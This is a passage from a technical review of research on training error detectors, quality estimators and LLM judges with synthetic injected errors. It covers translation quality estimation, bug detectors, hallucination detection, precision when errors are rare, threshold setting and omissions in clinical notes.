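|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 human-corrected translations | 0.399 | 0.525 | 0.394 | 0.490 |
| Masking | 0.332 | 0.500 | 0.290 | 0.418 |
| Translation model | 0.379 | 0.525 | 0.327 | 0.482 |
| Both (two estimators combined) | 0.399 | 0.546 | 0.373 | 0.506 |

The translation model's errors were better training data than masking in every column, and the combination roughly matched human corrections. Because the estimators were tested on natural errors, these results are unusually good evidence for synthetic training. But the conditions were favourable, since Tuan and colleagues used the same translation model that had produced the human-corrected data. The estimator was therefore trained on errors from the system it would later check. A company could do the same to monitor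 its own system, but this isn't possible for translations of unknown origin. The last row also has an advantage over the first because it combines two estimators, which often improves results whatever the training data.

The automatic labels can also be wrong, because a sentence usually has several good translations and a correct one that differs from the human version gets "bad" labels. In the synthetic English–German data, 38.2% of words were labeled "bad", compared with 27.8% in the human-corrected data. Some of the extra "bad" labels probably mark acceptable synonyms. Training on about half of the synthetic examples gave nearly the same accuracy on words as training on all of them.

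### Separating the generator from the annotator

In *Alleviating Distribution Shift in Synthetic Data for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, Geng, Lai and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the translation model's realistic errors and remove the wrong labels. Their method, ADSQE, uses one translation model to generate the flawed text and another to label it.

The generator uses constrained beam search. Ordinary beam search looks for the model's most probable translation, which may be worded quite differently from the human one. The constrained search keeps a word of the human translation whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. The output therefore differs from the human translation mainly where the model gives the human word a low probability, and fewer of the differences are harmless synonyms.

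One of the paper's examples starts from this human translation of a Chinese sentence:

> He still decided to take some actions without anyone's consent.

The synthetic version is:

> He still decided to take some action with his consent.

A program compares the two and provisionally marks the words that don't match. The annotator then looks at each marked word. If it gives the word a very low probability, the word counts as a critical error, and higher probabilities make it a major error, a minor error or no error at all. A further step uses grammar to extend the marks to whole phrases, because human annotators tend to mark phrases. In the example, "action with his" becomes "take some action with his consent". With n words in the translation, the score is

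s = 1 − (minor + 5 × major + 10 × critical) / n

where each name stands for the number of errors of that severity. Dividing by n removes the length penalty that comes from adding up errors. One major error in 10 words and two in 20 both give 0.5.

The annotator trains on the same sentence pairs that the generator uses to make errors, so it has in effect seen the right answers. This improves the labels, and the estimator still needs no reference when it is used.

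The two models have to be different because a translation model assigns high probability to its own output. When Geng and colleagues had a model trained on 5 million sentence pairs annotate its own translations, the resulting error rate was only 1.6%. For a model trained on 20 million pairs, it was 0.11%. When the larger model annotated the smaller one's translations, the rate was 19.2%.

The estimators trained on these labels differed accordingly. Geng and colleagues measured Spearman correlation, which compares how the estimator and human raters rank the translations, and multiplied it by 100. On English–German translations from 2023, the correlation was 25.9 when the smaller model had annotated its own output. It was 29.1 with a separate annotator of similar size that hadn't trained on the sentence pairs, 30.4 with one that had, and 35.8 with the larger annotator.

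Label quality mattered a great deal, and realistic errors with poor labels were of little use. Without the step that extends marks to phrases, the correlation fell from 35.8 to 31.0. When Geng and colleagues also removed the annotator and relied on the plain comparison with the human translation, the correlation fell to 11.2, even though the flawed translations were the same.

The next table compares ADSQE with two earlier methods. InstructScore used GPT-4 to generate errors of a requested severity. MQMQE masked parts of human translations, filled the gaps with unlikely words from a translation model, and used the same model to rate the severity of the errors. All the estimators in the table were trained only on synthetic data and tested on real translations with expert ratings.

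| Test set | InstructScore | MQMQE | ADSQE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German 2022 | 24.0 | 40.2 | 41.3 |
| Chinese–English 2022 | 13.5 | −0.9 | 26.3 |
| English–German 2023 | 12.1 | 24.1 | 35.8 |
| Chinese–English 2023 | 30.5 | 6.5 | 37.5 |
| Hebrew–English 2023 | 31.7 | 25.9 | 56.5 |

InstructScore had only 10,000 training examples, compared with 500,000 for the other two. When ADSQE was also trained on 10,000 examples, it still scored about 14 points higher than InstructScore. For Hebrew, which had no expert-rated training data, ADSQE slightly outscored the larger estimator COMETKiwi (55.0) and GPT-4 as a judge (54.6).

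Further training on expert ratings still raised ADSQE's score from 35.8 to 43.2 for English–German and from 37.5 to 46.4 for Chinese–English, so the human labels added something that the synthetic data lacked. The probability thresholds for the severity labels can also come from a validation set, so a developer who trains on "synthetic data alone" may still need some human ratings.

The method will also become harder to use as translation models improve, because a stronger generator's output looks more like a modern system's but contains fewer errors. Of the three generators that Geng and colleagues tested, the one trained on 20 million sentence pairs produced the most realistic translations, but its error rate was only 0.58%. The one trained on 5 million pairs had an error rate of 27.0% and gave the best estimator. Greater realism and a higher error rate each helped when the researchers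 held the other constant.

### Errors aimed at known weaknesses

A developer who already knows what an estimator overlooks can inject exactly those errors. Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *MetricX-24*, did this for MetricX-25's predecessor, which scores translations from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). They made seven kinds of synthetic training example:

| Category | How they made it | Label |
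|---|---|---|
| Empty translation | Leave the text blank | 25 |
| Gibberish | Pick random words in the right language | 25 |
| Fluent but unrelated | Use the human translation of another sentence | 25 |
| Undertranslation | Remove a sentence, or the last 20% to 80% of the words | 5 to 25 |
| Duplication | Repeat the whole translation | 25 |
| Missing punctuation | Remove the final mark from a human translation | 1 |
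| Matches the reference | Use the human translation unchanged | 0 |

The last category contains no errors and teaches the metric to score good human translations highly. The final models didn't use the duplication examples, because they learned to recognise duplication without them.

Juraska and colleagues made test examples in the same way from a later year's translations and counted how often the metric ranked a pair of texts correctly. The figures below are for two versions of the metric that don't use a reference. In the second stage of training, both versions used the same expert ratings, but only one also used synthetic examples.

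| Test | Without synthetic examples | With them | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty translation | 69.9% | 93.6% | +23.7 |
| Gibberish | 99.9% | 99.7% | −0.2 |
| Fluent but unrelated | 82.4% | 99.3% | +16.9 |
| Undertranslation | 81.3% | 96.5% | +15.3 |
| Duplication | 63.0% | 84.4% | +21.4 |
| Missing punctuation | 77.8% | 69.3% | −8.5 |
| Matches the reference | 63.0% | 62.1% | −0.9 |
| Human-rated, English–German | 60.1% | 60.3% | +0.2 |
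| Human-rated, Chinese–English | 53.8% | 53.8% | 0.0 |
| Human-rated, English–Chinese | 56.3% | 55.9% | −0.4 |

The last three rows show how often the metric agreed with expert raters when comparing two real translations of the same passage. This agreement stayed practically the same even though the metric improved greatly on four synthetic categories. Juraska and colleagues could run each experiment only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

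There are two possible explanations for the flat score on human-rated data. Translations with these faults are rare in that data, so an estimator could get much better at catching them without visibly changing the average. Or the metric may have learned to recognize how Google made the examples rather than the faults in general. The synthetic test can't settle this, since its undertranslations, like the training examples, are missing a sentence or the end of the text. Real translations with missing content could settle it, if somebody labelled enough of them.

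More human ratings also fixed much of the problem. When the second stage of training included older, non-expert ratings covering many more languages, accuracy on undertranslation rose from 81.3% to 93.5% without any synthetic examples. Adding the synthetic examples then raised it by less than 4 percentage points.

The metric did worse on missing punctuation. Juraska and colleagues suspect that some of the human translations from which they removed the final punctuation mark weren't good to begin with. If so, a label of 1 out of 25 is far too lenient for those translations, and training on it teaches the metric to miss real faults.

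### Labelling natural outputs

A developer can avoid the mismatch between injected and natural errors by leaving the model's outputs unaltered and automating only the labelling. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector called TokenHD this way in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. It scores each token (a word or part of a word) from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be part of an error.

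GPT-4o-mini supplied the outputs by solving mathematics problems. The labelling had four steps:

1. Four other language models each read the solution and quote the parts that are wrong. Each model does this several times, and the results are averaged.
2. Another model call matches the quotations to the solution, because only 64% of them repeated its text exactly. After up to three rounds, 98% matched.
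3. A weighted average combines the four models' labels. The weights come from a small set that stronger models had labelled. OpenAI's o4-mini got about 60% of the weight.
4. A filter removes solutions that reach a wrong final answer but have no marked error, along with solutions on which the labels are too inconsistent.

A weighted average of the four scored 78.2 on a measure of agreement with the stronger models' labels, compared with 60.2 for a plain average. The filter requires the correct final answers, so making the training data requires references, though TokenHD runs without them.

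Min and colleagues measured F1 over the tokens that the detector marked in flawed solutions, and the share of tokens it correctly left unmarked in sound ones. On a standard set of mathematics problems, the largest TokenHD, with 8 billion parameters, scored 64.6 on the first measure and 98.7 on the second. The same underlying model scored 49.5 and 99.8 when prompted without special training, and o4-mini scored 71.4 and 99.9.

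A score of 98.7 on sound solutions means that 1.3% of their tokens are wrongly marked. That could be a few marks in nearly every solution, or one solution in 77 marked from beginning to end. Someone who wants to hold back flawed solutions needs to know how many sound ones have any mark at all, which can't be calculated from the token average.

The next table shows results for outputs that came from another model or contained code. Each cell gives F1 on flawed answers, then the share of tokens the detector left unmarked in sound answers. The last column is for a detector whose training data also included code and answers by Gemini 2.0 Flash.

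| Model and task | Trained on GPT-4o-mini's mathematics | Trained on the wider mix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, mathematics | 64.6 / 98.7 | 64.6 / 98.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, CodeElo | 49.4 / 99.0 | 73.6 / 95.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, LiveCodeBench-Lite | 41.3 / 98.7 | 70.2 / 93.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, mathematics | 41.4 / 95.9 | 42.5 / 97.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, CodeElo | 22.4 / 94.7 | 68.2 / 91.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, LiveCodeBench-Lite | 27.6 / 97.6 | 56.8 / 90.0 |

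Training on natural errors still left a transfer gap, as it had with Goyal and Durrett's human labels. TokenHD held up well on mathematics by Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5, but its F1 fell by 23 points on Gemini's mathematics. It did even worse on code. Training on code closed most of that gap, but the detector then flagged about five times as many tokens as before in correct code by GPT-4o-mini, and about two to four times as many in Gemini's.

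Adding Gemini's own mathematical answers to the training data raised F1 by only 1 point, so the origin of the training errors doesn't explain the gap in the row for Gemini's mathematics. Gemini's mathematical errors may be harder to detect, or the models that labelled them may have done so less consistently.

Language models also produced the test labels, so the results need some caution. GPT-5 and o3 labelled the mathematics, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the code. Human raters, helped by another language model, gave the labels an average of 4.63 out of 5 for mathematics and science and 4.55 for code. But if o4-mini and the test labellers miss the same kinds of error, the test won't penalise a detector for missing them too. Min and colleagues also didn't train the same model on injected errors, so their results can't show how much it gained from training on natural errors instead.

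### Comparing the gains

The studies used different tasks and measures, so their gains can't be ranked by size. They also varied in how well they isolated the remedy:

| Remedy | What changed | Result on natural errors | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write the bugs (McAleese and colleagues) | Subtler bugs, and a known bug to judge critiques by | Preferred in 62.7% of comparisons | ChatGPT, which had different training |
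| A translation model makes the errors (Tuan and colleagues) | The kinds of error | Word-level correlation up by 0.047 for German and 0.025 for Chinese | Masking, with the same estimator |
| Another model labels them (Geng and colleagues) | The labels | Correlation up from 25.9 to 35.8 | The generator labelling its own output |
| Errors target weak points (Juraska and colleagues) | The coverage of rare failures | Agreement changed by −0.4 to +0.2 points | The same metric without synthetic examples |
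| Models label natural outputs (Min and colleagues) | The errors are natural | F1 up from 49.5 to 64.6 | The same model without training |

The translation studies have the cleanest comparisons, and they suggest that a developer should put at least as much effort into the labels as into the errors. The CriticGPT results suggest the same, since its critics did badly when the contractors had no known bug to judge by.

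### When covering the errors isn't enough

An obvious goal for all these methods is to inject every error the system makes. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) came close in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* and still had poor results. They tried to get small language models to notice and correct their own mistakes in four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles.

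One fifth of the training solutions contained one to four injected errors. For example, a correct solution adds 9,872 and 86,380 to get 96,252. The altered solution gives 106,252, then the words "Ah! I made a mistake", then the correct sum. The model learned to produce the admission and the correction, but the researchers excluded the wrong step from the training loss so that the model wouldn't learn to make the error.

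They designed the injector after reading the errors of models trained only on correct solutions. To measure its coverage, they took 100 faulty multiplications from each model, cut them off just before the first mistake and had the injector generate 10,000 wrong steps at that point. For the three models, the model's exact mistake appeared at least once among them in 95.3%, 99.0% and 96.0% of cases.

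To test recognition, Wu and colleagues cut a solution off just after its first error and let the trained model continue. Some errors were injected, and others were natural errors made by the model trained on correct solutions. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of injected errors but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma 3 recognised 83% of injected errors and 20% of natural ones. Qwen2.5 did best on multiplication, where it recognised 100% of injected errors and 78% of natural ones, but it corrected 99% of the injected errors and only 40% of the natural ones. The training raised the share of correct final answers by about 10 points on Sudoku for two of the three models and by little or nothing elsewhere.

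Coverage here means only that the injector could have produced the error at that step, not that the training data contained many similar steps. The injector chose positions at random, whereas a model's own mistakes presumably cluster where it finds the calculation hard. In Odunlami and colleagues' terms, the synthetic examples may cover the real ones while the density ratio is still large, and a guarantee then requires much more data. The results for multiplication fit this reading, though two models are weak evidence. The injector gave the exact natural error a probability above 15% in 70% of cases for Qwen2.5 and in 30% for Gemma 3. Qwen2.5 also recognised far more of its errors than Gemma 3 did.

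Another likely cause is that a model has trouble detecting its own mistakes because it gave them a high probability when it made them. Injected errors often fall on steps that the model would have got right, so it gives the wrong number a low probability, a signal that natural errors lack. Geng and colleagues' translation models similarly found almost no errors in their own output.

An estimator has an advantage here because it is usually a different model from the one it checks. Its task is also easier, because it only has to score a wrong step lower than a right one, while a model correcting itself has to interrupt its own solution and find the right step. The recognition test required the model to write a fixed phrase, so it resembles a yes/no flag at a single threshold. The model might have given that phrase a higher probability after wrong steps than after right ones and still seldom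 have written it. Wu and colleagues also didn't count unnecessary admissions of error, so they report detection rates without false-alarm rates.

Min and colleagues tested whether showing a model where its errors are helps it correct them. They gave GPT-4o-mini mathematics problems that it had answered wrongly and allowed it three more attempts. It solved 16.9% of them when told only that its answer was wrong, 19.9% when given TokenHD's marks on the suspect passages, and 20.3% when given the marks from the test labels. Even with almost perfect information about where the errors were, it failed to solve four out of five problems, so a low correction rate in Wu and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence against training an estimator on the same errors. The fall in recognition is more worrying, because an estimator also has to recognise errors.

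## How many flags are right when real errors are rare

In many of the tests described so far, a large share of the texts contained errors. That share can be much smaller in ordinary use, and then most of an estimator's flags may be wrong, even if it detects natural errors as reliably as injected ones.

### How precision depends on rarity

Precision, the share of flags that are right, follows from three numbers:

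precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

- π is the share of outputs that are flawed.
- d is the detection rate.
- f is the false-alarm rate.

The top line counts the right flags, and the bottom line adds the wrong ones.

Suppose an estimator detects 90% of flawed outputs and flags 10% of sound ones. In a balanced test set of 1,000 outputs, it flags 450 of the 500 flawed ones and 50 of the 500 sound ones, so its precision is 90%. Now suppose only one output in 1,000 is flawed. Among 100,000 outputs, the same estimator flags 90 of the 100 flawed ones and 9,990 of the 99,900 sound ones, so its precision is 90 / 10,080, or about 0.9%.

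The next table adds an estimator that raises a tenth as many false alarms. The 14% is the share of flawed summaries in Goyal and Durrett's CNN/Daily Mail test, and the 1.7% is the share of flawed peer reviews in Lin and colleagues' sample.

| Share of outputs flawed | 90% detection, 10% false alarms | 90% detection, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 14% | 59% | 94% |
| 1.7% | 14% | 61% |
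| 0.1% | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| 0.05% | 0.4% | 4.3% |

When errors are rare, detecting more of them barely raises precision, the share of flags that are right. Suppose one output in 1,000 is flawed and the estimator wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% then raises precision from 0.9% to 1.0%. For half of the flags to be right at 90% detection, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.09%.

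An estimator with low precision can still be useful. In the example, only 10 of the 89,920 outputs that pass are flawed, about a ninth of the original rate. However, somebody has to check or discard 10,080 outputs to catch 90 errors.

### Bug detectors that failed in real code

Learned bug detectors for software had the same problem. He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) report in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* that earlier detectors were over 90% accurate on injected bugs, but their precision in real software repositories was below 10%, and in one case 2%. They cite an estimate of about one buggy program for every 2,000 correct ones. The models are small and long out of date, but the study is still useful because it separates the effect of bugs being rare from the effect of real bugs differing from injected ones.

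The bugs are small mistakes, such as a wrong variable, a wrong operator or two swapped arguments, that a programmer can fix by changing a word or two. In an image-processing library, for example, a function checks the horizontal shift `x_px` where it should check the vertical shift `y_px`.

He and colleagues trained a detector of wrong variables on a balanced set with injected bugs, then ran it on three test sets:

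1. 336 sound functions and the same functions with an injected bug in each.
2. The same 336 sound functions and 336 real bugs taken from the revision histories of public projects.
3. The same 336 real bugs and 61,539 sound functions.

From the first set to the second, only the bugs changed, and the detection rate fell by 56 percentage points and precision by 7. From the second to the third, only the number of correct functions changed, and precision fell to 3%.

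These steps make the different bugs look almost harmless to precision, but that is partly because the first comparison used balanced sets. For another version of their model, also trained only on injected bugs, He and colleagues give enough detail to work out the false-alarm rate. It caught 35% of the real bugs at a precision of 3.4%, which implies about 3,350 false flags, or 5.4% of the sound functions. If detection on injected bugs was 56 points higher, at about 91%, precision in the four possible cases would be:

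| Detection rate | Balanced set | 183 sound functions per bug |
|---|---|---|
| 91%, as on injected bugs | 94% | 8% |
| 35%, as on real bugs | 87% | 3% |

In both rows, precision falls mainly because bugs are rare. At the realistic ratio, switching from synthetic to real bugs also cuts precision by more than half. This detector misses almost two-thirds of the real bugs at any ratio.

Injecting harder bugs didn't solve either problem. BugLab, an earlier system, trains a second model to choose which bugs to inject. A different type of detector found 36% of the real wrong-variable bugs when trained on random bugs and 51% when trained on BugLab's. But by the same arithmetic, its false-alarm rate rose from about 15% to 24%, and its precision stayed near 1%.

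### Injected bugs first, then real ones

He et al. responded by training their model in two phases. For wrong-variable bugs, the first phase used 147,409 correct functions and a damaged copy of each. Because the two versions differ by only a word or so, an extra loss term penalised the model for representing them too similarly.

The second phase used 626 real bugs and 118,888 sound functions from the same projects. A model can do well on such a set by calling everything sound. To counter this, both phases used a loss that gives little weight to easy examples:

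−(1 − p)² log p

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The first factor is 0.0001 when p is 0.99 and 0.25 when p is 0.5, so the thousands of sound functions that the model already classifies correctly have little influence.

Half of the real data went into training, a quarter into choosing settings and a quarter into the final test. The split was by project, so that the detector couldn't benefit from having seen other code by the same programmers. The table shows the results on real bugs, with false-alarm rates calculated from the paper's counts:

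| Bug and training data | Detection | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong variable: injected bugs only | 35.4% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Wrong variable: real bugs only | 0% | 0% | None flagged |
| Wrong variable: both mixed together | 24.1% | 2.2% | 5.7% |
| Wrong variable: injected bugs in both phases | 6.3% | 0.06% | 35.6% |
| Wrong variable: injected, then real | 13.7% | 0.04% | 64.8% |
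| Wrong operator: injected bugs only | 49.1% | 5.4% | 9.7% |
| Wrong operator: real bugs only | 25.9% | 0.3% | 47.7% |
| Wrong operator: both mixed together | 41.5% | 3.3% | 13.0% |
| Wrong operator: injected bugs in both phases | 5.9% | 0.2% | 26.9% |
| Wrong operator: injected, then real | 44.0% | 0.5% | 52.3% |

The rows with injected bugs in both phases show the effect of the imbalance alone, because the second phase kept the large number of sound functions but replaced the real bugs with injected ones. Precision rose sharply, but detection collapsed. Using real bugs in the second phase improved both. Mixing all the data worked badly, presumably because the injected bugs outnumbered the real ones by more than 100 to one.

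For wrong operators, two-phase training had almost no downside, since detection fell only from 49% to 44%. For wrong variables, the final detector finds just 46 of 336 bugs. A developer could also have reduced false alarms by raising the threshold of the detector trained only on injected bugs, so a fair comparison has to cover all thresholds. He and colleagues used average precision, which summarises precision across the range of detection rates. For both wrong operators and wrong variables, average precision was three to four times as high with two-phase training as with injected bugs alone. Two-phase training had no clear advantage for swapped arguments, where precision rose from 1.3% to 73.7% but detection fell from 39.8% to 5.7%. A stricter threshold might have had the same effect.

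The final check was to scan the current code of more than a thousand other projects. He and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen warnings of each kind and sorted them into bugs, matters of code quality and false alarms:

| Warning | Bugs | Code quality | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong variable | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong operator | 6 | 80 | 14 |
| Wrong operator, common style warnings removed | 37 | 11 | 52 |
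| Swapped arguments | 17 | 3 | 80 |

For wrong operators, precision was 86% if breaches of coding conventions count as errors and 6% if they don't. The detector had learned to report such breaches because its training data included programmers' corrections of them as "real bugs". For swapped arguments, precision was at most 20%, far below the test figure of 73.7%, which was based on only 19 flags. Detection rates can't be calculated from the scan because nobody checked the unflagged code for bugs.

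### Later tests of the same idea

The closest later study, *Can we learn from developer mistakes?* (Richter, 2022), trained a model called RealiT on injected bugs and then on 33,000 real corrections. Adding the real corrections raised the share of 2,028 real bugs that the model located correctly from 30.9% to 44.2%, and lowered false alarms from 33.4% to 29.5%. When trained without injected bugs, the model located only 16.1%. So both kinds of data helped, as they had for He and colleagues, and even about 1,000 real corrections improved the results.

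But Richter used equal numbers of buggy and sound functions in both phases, and the false-alarm rate stayed far too high for real code. If one function in 1,000 were buggy, only about 0.15% of RealiT's flags would point to an actual bug. Richter accepts a slightly higher false-alarm rate than some older models had because RealiT locates nearly twice as many bugs. One of those models located 23.0% of the bugs at a false-alarm rate of 25.6%. Compared with that model, RealiT would raise about 190 extra false alarms for each extra bug it located at that bug rate. The replication supports training on real bugs, but the low false-alarm rates in the 2022 study seem to need a realistic imbalance between buggy and sound functions as well.

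As RealiT became better at real bugs, the share of injected bugs it located fell from 84.5% to 76.0%. *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (2023) similarly reports that models tuned on real bugs did worse on synthetic bugs than models tuned on synthetic ones. Its real bugs came from different projects, which may account for some of the difference. In both studies, a developer who judged the second phase by a test on injected bugs could have rejected it.

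Tests built from real bugs can also mislead. In *The Power of Types*, Varró (2024) found that many wrong-variable bugs in existing collections involve the wrong type of data, such as text where the program needs a number. An ordinary type checker can catch these, so a detector's score may overstate how much it would help a programmer who already uses a type checker.

Newer tools built on large language models do much better on small collections. *BugScope* (2025) describes a tool that used Claude 3.7 to find 29 of 33 known bugs and 8 new ones, with a precision of 86%. But the researchers built the collection from published bug reports, so the result is weak evidence of precision across a whole repository in which bugs are rare.

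### Genuine errors in peer reviews

Lin and colleagues tested their detector on real peer reviews with errors at their natural frequency, which is closer to how estimators are normally used. The detector, a version of Qwen3-32B trained only on injected errors, caught all 20 flawed reviews. But it also flagged 252 of the 1,141 sound reviews (a false-alarm rate of 22.1%), so only 20 of its 272 flags were right, a precision of 7.4%.

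On NeurIPS reviews with injected errors, the same detector had a precision of 87% and a detection rate of 85%. Lin and colleagues' figures imply a balanced test set and a false-alarm rate of about 13%. If errors had occurred at their natural rate, the same detection and false-alarm rates would have given a precision of 10.5%. Rarity explains most of the fall in precision from 87% to 7.4%, and the higher false-alarm rate on the real sample explains the rest.

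With only 20 errors, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 83% to 100%, since 0.83²⁰ is about 2.5%.

The two experts read the reviews without seeing any detector's output. If the detector had helped to find the errors, the result would mean little. Lin and colleagues did use the detector to collect a separate set of examples, for which experts checked 200 flagged passages and confirmed 11 errors. That set can't be used to measure what share of errors the detector catches, because it contains none that the detector missed. It does give a second estimate of precision, 5.5%, which is close to the first.

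The experts may still have overlooked some errors. If they missed another 20 flawed reviews, and the detector flagged these no more often than sound ones, it would have caught about 24 of the 40 flawed reviews, or 61%. Some of the 252 flags counted as false would have been correct, but precision would still have been only 9%.

Other models' results on the same reviews make the benefit of training on injected errors look modest:

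| Model | Flawed reviews caught, of 20 | False flags, of 1,141 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained on injected errors | 20 | 252 | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted only | 19 | 337 | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted only | 20 | 376 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted only | 17 | 3 | 85% |

Training removed a quarter of Qwen's false alarms. The trained model also caught one more error, but that could easily be chance. Claude Opus 4.7 missed three errors but raised only three false alarms. The 95% interval for its detection rate runs from about 62% to 97%, so it might miss a much larger share of errors in a larger sample. Claude would still be the better detector here for most purposes, at least if cost doesn't matter.

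This was hard to predict from the tests on injected errors. Trained detectors far outscored every prompted model in those tests, including GPT-5.2, but Claude wasn't among the models tested. The tests may also differ from the one on real reviews in other ways. GPT-OSS-120B's false-alarm rate fell from about 80% in the balanced test to 33% on the real sample, while the trained detector's rose.

Lin and colleagues propose their detector as a first filter, with a person or a stronger model making the final decision. That is a reasonable use for a precision of 7%. A person would read about 14 flagged reviews for each genuine error, compared with 58 without the filter. Rejecting flagged reviews automatically would be harder to justify, because it would discard 252 sound reviews along with the 20 flawed ones. The experts also found that some false alarms came from reviewers quoting an exaggerated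 claim from the paper under review, which a reader can sort out quickly.

### Setting a threshold

A developer who wants to use an estimator has to choose a threshold for the outputs it will actually check. Training by ranking doesn't supply one, and a threshold chosen on injected errors can fail on real text, as the next section describes for clinical notes. He and colleagues come closest to a good procedure, since they chose their settings on real bugs at a realistic ratio and tested on other projects. The same principle gives these steps:

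1. **Label a random sample from actual use.** The people who label it shouldn't see the estimator's scores. Keep part of the sample for a final check.
2. **Fix a tolerable false-alarm rate.** This depends on how many sound outputs the staff can afford to check, or the users can afford to lose.
3. **Set the threshold on the sound outputs.** For a false-alarm rate of 1%, it is the score that 1% of them fall below.
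4. **Read off the detection rate on the flawed outputs, with its interval.** Then calculate precision from the natural share of errors.

Suppose a company produces 10,000 summaries a week and has time to check about 100 sound ones that are wrongly flagged, which allows a false-alarm rate of about 1%. In a labelled sample of 2,000, people find 40 flawed summaries (2%), and the estimator catches 26 of them at the chosen threshold. Its detection rate is therefore 65%, with a 95% interval from about 48% to 79%. In a typical week, it would raise about 130 right flags and 98 wrong ones, for a precision of 57%. The company should then check both rates on labelled outputs it set aside, because a threshold tends to look slightly better on the data used to choose it.

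Finding the flawed outputs takes the most work. At one error in 1,000, people would have to read about 40,000 outputs to find 40 flawed ones. Reading every flagged output and only a sample of those that passed takes less work, but the result is less certain. In the peer-review test, people could have read the 272 flagged reviews and a random 300 of the other 889, about half of the total. If they had found no errors in those 300, there could still have been as many as 7 in the 589 unread reviews, and the detector might have caught only 20 of 27 errors, or 74%.

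The developer needs to repeat the procedure when the generating model changes. The new model may make errors that the estimator is worse at detecting, as TokenHD was with Gemini's mathematics, or word its correct outputs in ways that trigger more false alarms. Even if the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, precision can fall because the new model makes fewer errors. If reviewers made half as many errors, for example, the peer-review detector's precision would drop from 7.4% to 3.8%.

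## Omissions and other fluent failures that judges miss

Most of the evidence on omissions comes from prompted LLM judges that researchers tested on injected errors but didn't train on them. The results therefore concern what a model can detect without a reference, and are only indirectly relevant to training an estimator.

Most of the studies are in medicine, where an omission can seriously harm a patient. A consultation note that leaves out a patient's allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin reads as well as one that includes it. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of software that drafts notes from recorded consultations, in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of the errors found.

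### Removing one fact from a clinical note

To test whether judges can find omissions, Fox and colleagues needed notes that were certain to lack a known fact. Clinicians' notes had too many discrepancies, so they worked from the transcripts. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and three further model calls checked the list. On 27 invented consultations, this procedure recovered 646 of the 650 facts the human writers listed. The researchers then repaired each note until it matched its list, and removed one fact from a copy of it.

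Removing a fact was difficult because 32% of the facts in the repaired notes appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, a panel of models accepted only 71. Most of the rejected notes still contained the fact or no longer read naturally.

The researchers also deliberately left traces of some deleted statements. Suppose a note records the clindamycin allergy under "History" and mentions it again under "Plan" as the reason the doctor chose another drug. Deleting both mentions is a complete removal, as in 150 of the test pairs. Deleting only the "History" entry leaves a restatement, as in 57 pairs. In another 86 pairs, a fragment of the deleted statement remains.

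The main test used 495 of the collection's 500 pairs, made up of these 293 omissions and 202 pairs in which the flawed note adds or alters a fact. False alarms were measured on 112 sound notes.

### Eight judges and their results

The eight judge designs differ in what the judge checks, how it answers and how many times it is asked. All used the same GPT-family model with reasoning switched off. In the table, the two columns of decimals give paired discrimination, where 0.5 is chance, and the last two columns give results on single notes.

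| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Added or altered facts | Omissions | Omissions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Faithfulness | 0 to 10 | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Faithfulness | 0 to 10 | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Faithfulness and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
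| Faithfulness and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Faithfulness and completeness | 0 to 10 | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Faithfulness and completeness | 0 to 10 | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Every design detected added or altered facts much better than omissions. Fox and colleagues call detection usable if a design keeps false alarms at 10% or below and detects errors clearly more often than it raises false alarms. No design met that standard for omissions. A different threshold wouldn't have helped much, because the AUC for omissions was between 0.503 and 0.575.

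When the judge gave a single score for faithfulness and completeness, the flawed note and its sound version tied in 63% of the omission pairs. The judge scored the sound version higher in 27% and the flawed note higher in 10%. Asking the judge eight times and averaging its scores broke many of the ties and raised those shares to 43% and 16%.

Even this last design, the best of the eight, scored only 0.526, close to chance, when a restatement of the removed fact remained. It scored 0.690 when the fact was removed completely. The importance of the fact made less difference, with scores of 0.683 for critical facts and 0.568 for peripheral ones.

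The lack of usable detection applies only to this model. When Fox and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the prompt that asks for a single score on both criteria, it detected 19.9% of omissions with a false alarm rate of 2.1%. It was still far better at detecting added or altered facts, with a paired discrimination of 0.961, compared with 0.683 for omissions. Gemini can't run with its reasoning switched off, so some of its advantage may come from reasoning.

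### Why an omission gives the judge nothing to check

A judge can check a note for faithfulness by looking in the transcript for support for each statement. This check misses an omitted allergy because the note contains no statement about it. To find the omission, the judge would have to start from the transcript, decide which facts belong in the note and look for each one. A question such as "Is anything important missing?" doesn't specify which facts to look for.

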